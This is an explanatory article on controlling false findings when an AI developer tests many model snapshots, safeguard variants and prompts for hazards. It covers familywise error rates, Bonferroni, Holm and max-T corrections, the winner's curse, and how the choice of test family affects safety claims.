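# Controlling error rates when many model versions, checkpoints and prompts are tested

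## Why testing many model versions produces wrong answers

Before releasing a large language model, an AI company tests many versions of it, under many conditions, for unwanted behaviour and dangerous abilities. Each test samples only a small part of what the model might do, so chance makes every result a little too high or too low. A single result with a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong is still useful, but several hundred such results will almost certainly include errors. Someone who picks the most striking result will often pick an error.

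Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, and it arises wherever researchers use noisy data to answer many questions. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025), an essay about research on search and information retrieval, explains it with coins. A fair coin very rarely gives ten heads in ten tosses, so ten heads is good evidence of a trick coin. But if a hundred people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is about a 9% chance that at least one gets ten heads.

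### What a developer tests

A model under development exists in many versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model, lists several snapshots, or copies saved at different points in training, in addition to the final release candidate. Some snapshots had gone through safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions, which lack refusals and other safeguards so that testers can see the underlying ability. Anthropic ran each snapshot several times on tests in which the model uses tools to carry out a long task. Users of the finished model could also choose among four settings for how much effort it spends on reasoning, and each setting can give a different score.

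Safeguards further increase the number of versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, covers several versions of one OpenAI checkpoint (snapshot) with different safeguards switched on. An early version with the external filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Developers test so many versions because the differences between them can be large and real.

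A "variant" is any distinct thing that a developer tests: a snapshot, a fine-tune (a version with some extra training), or a model with a particular prompt, tool set-up or setting. The developer then tests each variant for several hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), hallucination, deception of users and how easily the model's reasoning can be monitored, among others. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities separately.

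The number of combinations to test multiplies with each factor a developer varies. A developer with 12 snapshots, 6 hazards and 5 prompts has 12 × 6 × 5 = 360 combinations to test, and running each at four effort settings makes 1,440. The number grows even faster when every variant is compared with every other. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of 8 models crossed with 5 prompts, which makes 40 combinations but 780 pairs.

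Few researchers treat evaluation scores as samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a "highest number is best" habit, in which papers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is more than noise. Arawjo cites a count of over 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### The vocabulary of a single test

Suppose a test runs one variant on 500 prompts that invite some harmful output. The test only estimates the variant's hazard rate, which is the true share of such prompts that lead it to produce that output. If the hazard rate is 2%, the variant should fail on about 10 of the 500 prompts, but another 500 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different count.

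The standard error measures this scatter. For a rate p and n independent prompts, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.63 percentage points here, or about 3 failures. The count will fall between 7 and 13 about three times out of four.

The usual way of turning a standard error into an error bar assumes that the scatter follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this makes error bars too small on tests of fewer than a few hundred items. For example, a variant with no failures in 100 prompts has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its safety were certain, but a variant with a true failure rate of 3% would also have no failures in 100 prompts about one time in twenty.

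A null hypothesis is the claim that a test assumes until the data count strongly enough against it. Suppose the developer tolerates a hazard rate of up to 2%, and the null hypothesis is that the variant's hazard rate is 2% or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true, calculated here for a hazard rate of exactly 2%, the highest the null allows. Sixteen failures in 500 prompts give a p-value of 4.7%. This means that a variant with a 2% hazard rate would have a 4.7% chance of failing 16 times or more, not that the tested variant has a 4.7% chance of being acceptable.

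The significance level, α, is the threshold the developer sets beforehand, usually 5%. The developer rejects the null if the p-value is at or below α, so in this test 16 or more failures count as a finding. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, and it depends on how far the true hazard rate is above the limit. The 500-prompt test flags the variant about 43% of the time if the true rate is 3%, and about 85% of the time if it is 4%, twice the limit.

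### Which mistake the significance level limits

A test can wrongly conclude that a variant is hazardous (a false alarm) or that it is acceptably safe (a false reassurance). A 5% significance level limits the rate of only one of these errors to 5%, and the choice of null hypothesis determines which one.

If the null hypothesis is that the hazard rate is 2% or less, rejecting it means raising an alarm, so the 5% significance level limits false alarms but not false reassurance. A developer who reads "no significant finding" as "safe" will wrongly clear a variant with a 4% hazard rate about 15% of the time, and one with a 3% rate more than half the time. These errors become more likely with fewer prompts, and a developer could clear almost any variant by running very few.

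The null hypothesis can also be reversed, so that it becomes "this variant's hazard rate is 2% or more". Rejecting it means declaring the variant acceptable, and the 5% threshold limits the chance of accepting a variant whose hazard rate is really 2% or more. Rejection requires 4 or fewer failures in 500 prompts. Allowing 5 would exceed the threshold, because a variant with a hazard rate of exactly 2% has a 6.5% chance of producing 5 or fewer. Under this rule, a variant with a true hazard rate of 1%, half the limit, passes only 44% of the time. Testing on more prompts would make it more likely to pass.

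On the same 500 prompts, 16 or more failures establish that the failure rate is above 2%, 4 or fewer establish that it is below 2%, and 5 to 15 establish neither.

### How the errors accumulate

A 5% level applies to one test. Suppose a developer runs m independent tests and every null is true. Each test avoids a false finding with probability 1−α, so all of them avoid one with probability (1−α)^m. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore

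1 − (1−α)^m.

At α = 5%, this probability is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. For the grid of 360 cells it is over 99.999999%, and the developer should expect 360 × 0.05 = 18 false findings. The m in the formula counts only the tests whose null is true, because an alarm about a variant that really does exceed the limit is correct.

The choice of null determines whether false findings are false alarms or false reassurances. If twenty variants all have a true failure rate exactly at the 2% limit, the first null gives a 62% chance that at least one has 16 or more failures and raises a false alarm. (The chance would be 64% if the test's error rate were exactly 5%, but failures come in whole numbers, so the actual rate is 4.7%.) The second null gives a 43% chance that at least one has 4 or fewer failures and wrongly passes as better than the limit. A developer who tests variants until one passes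 has a good chance of getting a pass without improving anything.

Results from real models can be hard to interpret. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a November 2024 tutorial, re-examined 25 models that other researchers had tested on school mathematics problems, both in the original wording and with the names and numbers changed. Four models showed a significant difference when each was tested separately at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 1.25 such results on average, and would produce four or more only about 3% of the time if the tests were independent. The four results are weaker evidence of a real effect than they appear, because the 25 tests were far from independent and one of the four models did better on the altered problems, whereas the disputed claim was that models do worse on them.

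### Shared test items and shared weights

Developers normally give every variant the same test prompts to make the comparison fair, but this also correlates the variants' errors. If a batch of 500 test prompts happens to contain more tricky ones than usual, every variant's failure count rises. The correlation is stronger between variants with the same or similar weights. Two snapshots from neighbouring points in training, or one snapshot with two different prompts, will tend to fail on the same items, so the second test repeats much of the first.

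If twenty variants behave identically, either all of them give a false finding or none does, so the chance of at least one is 5%, the same as for a single test. Most real sets of variants fall between identical and independent. The middle column below is for a one-sided test and normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of variants (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical).

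| Tests, all with true nulls | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 56% | 5% |

The formula overstates the risk when variants resemble one another. Arawjo finds that the basic corrections for multiple testing are too strict for the same reason when the compared conditions share items.

Dependence between tests makes it less likely that any false findings appear, but it doesn't change their average number. Twenty tests at the 5% level still produce one on average. When any do appear, there are about 1.6 on average if the tests are independent and nearly 3 if their correlation is 0.5. A developer who sees three neighbouring snapshots fail the same test may take the agreement as confirmation, when all three failed because of the same unlucky sample of prompts.

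According to the tutorial on the 25 models, the set included base models alongside their own fine-tuned versions, and several sizes from the same family, so the effective number of models was much smaller than 25. The tutorial therefore kept one model per family and tested the remaining seven as a group. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest, so the choice of which model to keep determined whether the result met the usual 0.05 threshold.

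Comparisons can also share a grader. Many developers use a second language model, an "LLM judge", to score the answers. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests run directly on raw judge scores gave too many false positives. For several common measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and human raters agreed at 0.80 to 0.90, a level researchers usually describe as almost perfect. When judge scores inflate false positives in this way, each test's error rate is above 5% even before errors accumulate across tests.

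### The winner's curse

Testing many versions also causes harm when the best scorer is selected, because its score tends to overstate its true performance. This tendency is called the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1971 work by Capen and colleagues on auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. They note that geneticists and clinical trialists know the problem well, but people who evaluate language models have largely ignored it.

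The twenty variants described earlier each have a true hazard rate of 2% and are tested on 500 prompts, so each should fail about 10 times. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the twenty counts is typically 5. A developer who picks that variant and quotes its score will report a hazard rate of 1.0%, half the true rate, even though the developer has reported the test result accurately. The chance of a count of 5 or lower is 6.5% for a variant the developer named in advance, but 74% for the lowest of twenty.

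Picking the variant with the lowest count is reasonable, because if the variants truly differ, it is probably one of the better ones. But the score that got it selected is a misleading estimate of its hazard rate, because picking the lowest score favors variants that scored low by chance. A larger test reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. With 5,000 prompts each, the lowest of the twenty would still score about 1.6%.

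If K scores have independent normal errors with standard error σ, the expected value of the largest error is about σ√(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a hazard rate, where lower is better, the relevant error is the lowest one, and its expected value is about −σ√(2 ln K). The expression σ√(2 ln K) is an upper bound on the expected largest error. Let M be the largest error. For any positive t, e^(tM) is no bigger than the sum of e^(t × error) over all K errors, and the average of that sum is K·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives an expected M of at most (ln K)/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2 ln K). The bound becomes accurate only slowly as K grows, and for small K it is considerably larger than the expected value of M.

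| Variants compared (K) | √(2 ln K) | Actual expected maximum, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |

For the twenty variants, the approximation puts the lowest reported rate at about 0.5%, while the exact calculation for normal errors gives 0.8%. The real average is 0.9%, because counts of rare failures have a shorter tail on the low side than a normal curve does. The table also shows that most of the bias arises early, since going from 20 variants to 1,000 less than doubles it.

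Correlated errors reduce the winner's curse too. An error that all variants share moves their scores together and gives none of them an advantage, so only the unshared part contributes to the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the expected bias falls to about 71% of what it would be if the errors were independent. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this result for equally good models tested on the same N tasks. In that case, the winner's expected overstatement is, to a first approximation, the expected maximum of a set of correlated normal errors, divided by √N.

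Xu and colleagues also estimated how much the leading score was overstated on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 software engineering tasks, using results from 173 models. Two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The simple formula, which assumes equal and independent competitors, would have given 5.8 points for 173 models. Its estimate is too high because only 13 models were in the leading group, and strong models tend to solve the same tasks. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a real leaderboard unless K counts only the serious contenders and σ includes only the errors they do not share.

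An inflation of 0.9 points is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025. Keeping the test items secret would not have reduced this inflation, because secrecy stops models from training on the answers but does not affect luck in which tasks are drawn.

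## Deciding what is being claimed and which tests belong together

A developer with results for twenty variants can draw several different conclusions from them, and the significance level each one needs depends on how many tests must succeed before the developer makes the claim. If one success in twenty is enough, every extra test adds another chance of a lucky result, so the level must be stricter than 5%. A claim that requires all twenty to succeed can be tested at 5% however many tests there are, because one lucky result is not enough to support it.

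### "At least one variant is hazardous"

Suppose the developer wants to know whether any of twenty variants exceeds a 2% limit on its hazard rate. The null hypothesis for each test is that the variant's rate is 2% or less, and the developer raises an alarm if any test rejects its null. Statisticians call this a union–intersection test because the null for the whole set is an intersection (every variant is within the limit) and the alternative is a union (at least one variant exceeds it). With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm can reach 64%.

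The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides α by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of the twenty. The developer then raises an alarm at 21 failures in 500 prompts instead of 16, which lowers the chance of catching a variant with a true hazard rate of 4% from 85% to 44%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer runs the suspect variant on another 2,000 prompts, a missed hazard may do far more harm than a false alarm, so the uncorrected 5% level is often better for a first screen. If the developer would abandon months of training because of an alarm, the correction may be worth the additional missed hazards.

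Researchers disagree about what a developer may conclude from a corrected alarm. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that a union–intersection test supports only the joint claim. In Rubin's example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and only biology gives a small p-value. The researcher may then conclude that attitudes differ by gender in at least one subject, but not that they differ in biology. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. A single pooled test of all the data supports only the joint claim, but Bonferroni's method also supports claims about individual subjects, because it keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% even when some of the nulls are false. Frane is right about the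 mathematics, so a developer who corrects in this way can name the variants that set off the alarm.

### "This variant passes every safety test"

The second claim is the developer's claim that one variant is below the limit on each of several hazards. The developer takes on the burden of proof, so for each hazard it has to reject the reversed null, which is that the hazard rate is at or above the limit.

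Drug regulation works in much the same way. In a non-inferiority trial, a company must show that its new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a fixed margin. A trial too small to settle the question counts against the drug. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014) discusses similar rules for generic drugs. The null hypothesis is that the generic is not equivalent to the original, meaning that the amount reaching the blood is either more than roughly 20% below the original's or more than roughly 25% above it. The company must reject both possibilities. It tests each at the 5% level, and the chance of wrongly declaring the drugs equivalent is still at most 5%.

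Berger calls this an intersection–union test. The claim is an intersection (within the limit on this hazard, and on that one, and on the rest), and the null is a union (over the limit on at least one). The proof that it needs no correction takes two lines. Suppose the variant is really at or above the limit on at least one hazard, and call that hazard j. Then

P(variant passes every test) ≤ P(variant passes test j) ≤ α.

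The first inequality holds because a variant cannot pass every test without passing test j. The second holds because test j has significance level α. The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, and it works for any number of hazards.

The probability is close to α when the variant is exactly at the limit on one hazard and far enough below it on the others that it is almost certain to pass those tests. A variant at the limit on two independent hazards would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time. The developer can't relax the thresholds on this basis, because it doesn't know which case applies.

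Requiring a model to pass every test makes a safe model more likely to fail. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would require each test to have a power of 98.9%.

Small tests make this much worse. A variant with a 1% hazard rate has a 44% chance of passing the 500-prompt test, but only a 0.7% chance of passing six independent ones. With 2,000 prompts per hazard, it would pass all six nearly 90% of the time. Positive correlation between the tests also helps, because a variant that passes one is more likely to pass the others.

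A safe model will therefore often fail a test or two, and the developer will be tempted to run the failed tests again. If the developer repeats a test with fresh prompts and accepts a pass on either run, the chance of wrongly passing a variant at the limit on that hazard rises from 5% to 9.75%.

### "One of our variants is safe, and we will release it"

The third claim also treats safety as something to prove, but it lets the developer choose among variants. Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer accepts only a variant with no failures at all. A variant with a true hazard rate of exactly 1% gets through 299 independent prompts without a failure with probability 0.99^299, which is 4.95%. Zero failures in 299 prompts therefore rejects a hazard rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. (With 298 prompts the probability is just above 5%.)

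This is a sound test of one variant that the developer named in advance. Now suppose the developer has 20 variants, all with a true hazard rate of 1%, and will release whichever one passes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^20 ≈ 64%.

The correction is needed again because one passing variant is enough for a release. Dividing α by 20 limits each variant's chance of passing wrongly to 0.25%. Each variant now needs 597 prompts without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.0025. If the variants' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes wrongly is then 4.8%. Sharing test prompts makes the results correlated, but this chance still cannot exceed 5%.

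With a 1% limit, testing m variants takes about 100 × ln(m/α) prompts per variant, so doubling the number of variants adds only about 69 prompts for each. But the stricter test rejects more good variants. A variant with a true hazard rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure, but only a 55% chance of completing 597.

Real releases usually combine the second claim with the third. Suppose there are 20 variants and 6 hazards, and the developer will release a variant only if it passes on all six. There are 120 tests, but the developer should divide α by 20. An unsafe variant is over the limit on at least one hazard. It has at most a 0.25% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 0.25% chance of passing all six. Across 20 variants, the chance of releasing any unsafe variant is at most 5%. Dividing by 120 would require 775 clean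 prompts for each variant and hazard instead of 597. The extra 178 aren't needed to meet the 5% limit, and they would make it harder for safe variants to pass.

### The case against adjusting

Researchers in medicine and psychology have argued for decades over whether to correct for multiple tests at all. The best-known argument against correction is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. He points out that a correction reduces false findings only by making researchers miss more real ones. He also argues that correcting assumes a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. Rothman thinks this is a poor starting point because scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He would rather scientists follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong than miss important findings.

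Perneger's 1998 article *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that a correction makes the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In one of Perneger's examples, which Frane quotes and considers nonsensical, a patient's blood test is abnormal but could count as normal if the doctor had also ordered a second test. *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data* (Savitz and Olshan, 1995) similarly objects that people doubt findings because of their context rather than the methods that produced them.

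The argument about the universal null is the weakest of these, because corrections do not assume that every null is true. The statistician Jelle Goeman shows this in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (2022), a response to an article by Rubin, using a cartoon in which scientists test whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne. If two colours do, uncorrected tests still have a 60% chance of at least one false finding, barely below the 64% when none does. Frane answers the point about missed findings by saying that researchers should avoid them with larger samples, not looser standards.

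Rubin's position is narrower than Rothman's. Rubin accepts that a correction is necessary when one significant result out of many is enough to support the claim. But a researcher who draws twenty separate conclusions from twenty tests has a 5% chance of error on each true null, however many other tests are run. The 64% figure is the chance that at least one of those conclusions is wrong, which is not a question the researcher asked. Rubin (2021) writes that researchers should not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

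Rubin also thinks that researchers often correct out of habit. He cites García-Pérez's review of 109 psychology articles that used corrections, all of which interpreted each test separately. In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher with p-values of 0.010 and 0.040 could reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, but only the first after halving the level to 2.5%.

Goeman finds this logic confusing. Under Rubin's rule, a scientist could use uncorrected tests to conclude that teal and mauve jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first. Goeman thinks a more precise claim should need stronger evidence. His one exception is that uncorrected testing might be defensible if the researcher presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis.

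When a developer is choosing what to release, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Because one pass out of twenty is enough for a release, Rubin's rule requires a correction. Calling the result a conclusion about variant 7 alone doesn't remove the need for one. A variant at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, but if all twenty are at the limit, every pass is an error, and the developer only considers releasing variants that pass.

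Rothman's argument also depends on which null the developer is testing. His advice is sensible when rejecting the null signals a possible hazard, because following up a false finding takes some computing time. But his reasons for tolerating errors no longer apply when rejecting the null means declaring a variant safe, because a false finding then puts a hazardous model into use.

### Where a family ends

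A family is the set of tests across which the developer controls an error rate. Frane describes the choice of family as "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size, and cites the statistician Rupert Miller's 1981 advice to look for a middle ground. Frane is replying to critics of correction, who often say that a family's boundaries are arbitrary because it could as easily contain every test in a researcher's career.

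Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, illustrate the difficulty with a study that compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for the Karnofsky index, a general measure of how well patients can function. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten tests gives 0.07, which is not significant. A second research group, which studies only the Karnofsky index, then asks for that part of the data. Because it runs only one test, it needs no correction and can report a significant effect from the same patients. The first team could have done so too if it had declared the index its main interest before collecting the data.

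Pawitan and Sjölander don't think logic alone can settle which group is right. In drug trials, regulators settle it by requiring companies to state their main hypothesis and analysis in advance. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease have adopted a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corrects for about a million tests. They apply it separately to each trait, however many they study, so even this very strict field chooses a convenient limit on which tests to correct together.

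A workable rule for a developer is to put two tests in the same family if a lucky result on either could lead to the same decision. Under this rule, testing more hazards does not enlarge the family if a variant must pass on all of them, but it does if the developer announces whichever passes it gets. With six independent hazards all at the limit, the chance of at least one false announcement is then 26%.

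Tests of all variants the developer might have released belong together, including those it tested and dropped. Whether to include other releases depends on whose risk matters. A customer choosing one model may care only about that release, while a regulator may want to know the chance that at least one release in a year was a mistake. With four releases a year, each with its error rate controlled separately at 5%, that chance could be as high as 18.5% if their results are independent.

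| Family | Variants that could lead to a release | Clean prompts needed per variant (1% limit) | Chance that a variant with a 0.1% hazard rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variant named in advance | 1 | 299 | 74% |
| One release | 20 | 597 | 55% |
| Four releases in a year | 80 | 735 | 48% |

Correcting for a whole year of releases instead of one adds 138 prompts per variant, a modest increase for a developer that can run tests automatically. Correcting for twenty variants instead of one adds more, and it is the most important correction for a developer to make.

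### How splitting and merging change the result

Suppose one of twenty variants has no failures in 500 prompts. Tested against a 1% limit on the failure rate, this gives a p-value of 0.66%. In a family of twenty the threshold is 0.25%, so the variant does not pass. But if the developer describes the work as four separate experiments with five variants each, the threshold is 1% and the variant passes on the same data. If all twenty variants had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass under this split is 12%.

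For alarms, the effect is reversed. A variant with 19 failures in 500 prompts also has a p-value of 0.66%, against the null that its hazard rate is 2% or less. It sets off an alarm in a family of five but not in a family of twenty. A developer that wants reassuring results could therefore split its families when it has to prove safety and merge them when someone else has to prove a hazard. Using a larger family is not always more cautious, and a reader who sees only the corrected results may not be able to tell whether the choice of family made them more or less reassuring.

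In some recent studies of language models, researchers guard against this by fixing their families of tests before they see the p-values. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the gaps between models on public leaderboards. He calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% level. Of 40 comparisons among five open models, 11 were unresolved when he treated each one separately and 14 when he corrected for all 40.

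For the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala declared two possible families. One contained only the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, and the other all 45 pairs. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved before any correction, so they remained unresolved in both families.

His figures imply that whether a fifth pair counts as resolved depends on the choice of family. Reliably detecting the gap between fifth and sixth place takes 5,786 questions without a correction, about 9,600 in the family of nine, and about 12,400 in the family of 45, which is slightly more than the test has. The test is therefore large enough for someone who cares only about neighbours in the ranking, but not for someone who wants to compare any two models. The observed difference is significant in both families, since its uncorrected p-value is 0.000058.

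In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model behaves as if it is reasoning step by step when nobody has asked it to. They grouped their tests "by their claims, not by convenience". They corrected the 16 results behind their main claims as one family. A second family contained 24 further checks that repeated the analysis with one ingredient left out each time, because these tested whether an existing claim was robust and did not make new ones.

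Eight of the 16 main results were controls, on tasks such as single-step arithmetic where the measure should be near zero. Before correction, seven of the 16 were significant, including one control with a p-value of 0.046. Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, raised that value to 0.461 and left the other six significant. Which tests were grouped together mattered little for this control, because correcting for even two tests would have made it non-significant.

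The correction did make the paper's measure look better, because it removed an unwelcome result. Singh and colleagues warn that this does not show that the control scores are really zero. To show that, they would have had to start from the null hypothesis that a score differs from zero by more than some margin, and reject it. Similarly, if a warning of a hazard is no longer statistically significant after a correction, the developer cannot treat that as evidence of safety.

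## Limiting the chance of any false finding

After deciding which tests form a family, a developer needs a rule for judging them together. The strictest common rule limits the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false finding in the family. If V is the number of true null hypotheses the developer rejects, the FWER is P(V ≥ 1).

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding. A procedure has weak control of the FWER at 5% if the FWER is at most 5% when every null in the family is true. It has strong control if the FWER is at most 5% whichever nulls are true. Suppose a developer compares ten snapshots with its released model, and begins with one overall test of whether the eleven models differ. If that test is significant at the 5% level, the developer tests each snapshot separately, also at 5%. When all eleven models are equally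 hazardous, a false finding can occur only if the overall test is falsely significant, so the FWER is at most 5%. But if one snapshot is far more hazardous and the other nine are only as hazardous as the released model, the overall test is almost certain to be significant. The developer then runs uncorrected tests on those nine snapshots, and if the tests are independent, it has a 37% chance of at least one false finding. Developers test snapshots because some may be hazardous, so they need strong control.

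### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

Bonferroni's method tests each of m nulls at the level α/m. Suppose m₀ of them are true. Then

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ (sum over the true nulls of P(p ≤ α/m)) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The first step is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is true however the events are related, so the method works for any correlation between the tests. It also works for any m₀, so the control is strong.

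The developer can divide α unequally if it fixes the shares in advance. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives an example with four outcomes weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Similarly, a safety team with an α of 5% could assign 2 percentage points to the hazard it would least like to miss.

Šidák's method replaces the union bound with the exact chance of at least one false finding in m independent tests, 1 − (1−a)^m, where a is the level of each test. Setting this equal to α gives a = 1 − (1−α)^(1/m). For ten tests and α = 5%, a is 0.512%, compared with Bonferroni's 0.5%. The gain is tiny, and the chance of a false finding can exceed 5% when tests are negatively correlated.

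Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's without new assumptions. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m. If it is no larger than that, the developer rejects that null and compares the next p-value with α/(m−1), then the next with α/(m−2), and so on. The developer stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects no more nulls.

Suppose comparing each of the ten snapshots with the released model gives the p-values below. Each null hypothesis is that the snapshot's hazard rate is no higher than the released model's, so rejecting it raises an alarm.

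| p-value | Holm threshold | Alarm at 5%, unadjusted | Alarm under Holm | Alarm under Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.0050 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.004 | 0.0056 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.006 | 0.0063 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.011 | 0.0071 | yes | no | no |
| 0.019 | 0.0083 | yes | no | no |
| 0.024 | 0.0100 | yes | no | no |
| 0.041 | 0.0125 | yes | no | no |
| 0.09 | 0.0167 | no | no | no |
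| 0.31 | 0.0250 | no | no | no |
| 0.62 | 0.0500 | no | no | no |

Unadjusted testing flags seven snapshots, Holm three and Bonferroni two. Šidák's threshold of 0.0051 flags the same two as Bonferroni's. The four snapshots that only the unadjusted tests flag remain suspect. If the null hypotheses were reversed, so that a rejection meant "safer than the released model", the developer could make that claim for three snapshots under Holm, instead of seven without adjustment.

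Holm's method never rejects fewer nulls than Bonferroni's, because its lowest threshold is Bonferroni's α/m and all the others are higher. The higher thresholds are safe because they apply only after other nulls have been rejected. When the developer first rejects a true null, every null rejected before it was false, so all m₀ true nulls were still in the running and the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

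Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value and works down. As soon as one p-value is below its threshold, the developer rejects that null and all those with smaller p-values. With two p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Hochberg's method rejects both nulls and Holm's rejects neither, since 0.03 is above 0.025. The two methods agree on the ten snapshots. According to the FDA, Hochberg's method usually controls the error rate for positively correlated tests, though this is not guaranteed, and it fails for some negatively correlated tests.

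### Using the correlation between variants

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods prepare for the worst possible relation between the tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the variants' errors are positively correlated. The max-T method estimates this correlation from the data and relaxes the threshold accordingly. For the ten snapshots, it works as follows:

1. Run the released model and all ten snapshots on the same 500 prompts, and record the results in a table with one row per prompt.
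2. For each snapshot, calculate T, the amount by which its failure rate exceeds the released model's, divided by the standard error of that difference.
3. Draw 500 rows at random from the table, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for every snapshot.
4. Recalculate each snapshot's difference on the drawn rows, subtract its original difference, and divide by the standard error. The subtraction centres the results on zero, as if no snapshot differed from the released model. Keep only the largest of the ten values.
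5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times, and find the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. Raise an alarm for every snapshot whose T is higher.

A false alarm happens only if the largest chance deviation among the harmless snapshots exceeds the cut-off. Step 5 sets the cut-off so that the largest chance deviation among all ten snapshots exceeds it about 5% of the time. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between snapshots, because a prompt that several snapshots fail in the original table is one they also fail in every draw that includes it.

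The gain from this depends on how correlated the tests are. When ten snapshots are compared with one reference model, the ten values of T have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the eleven models' errors are independent, because random error in the reference model's score affects every comparison. If the errors are normal, the cut-off then corresponds to a p-value of 0.0071 instead of Bonferroni's 0.005, and the developer raises three alarms from the list above. At a correlation of 0.8, the cut-off is 0.013 and the developer raises four. If the tests were perfectly correlated, the cut-off would be 0.05 and the developer would raise all seven alarms.

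Drawing rows in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the eleven results within each row among the eleven models. *Multiple testing* (2026), an overview of the field, traces max-T to Westfall and Young's 1993 work and says the bootstrap version is also called Romano–Wolf. Many authors reserve that name for a stepwise version, which removes the snapshots already flagged and recalculates the cut-off for the rest, as Holm's method does.

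The permutation version always has weak control. It has strong control if the p-values of the true nulls have the same joint distribution whether or not the other nulls are true, a condition that *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) calls subset pivotality. Shuffling results between models can break this condition. If one snapshot fails very often, the shuffle spreads its failures over the other ten models and distorts their cut-off. The bootstrap keeps each snapshot's results in their own column, but its cut-off is approximate and needs a fairly large sample.

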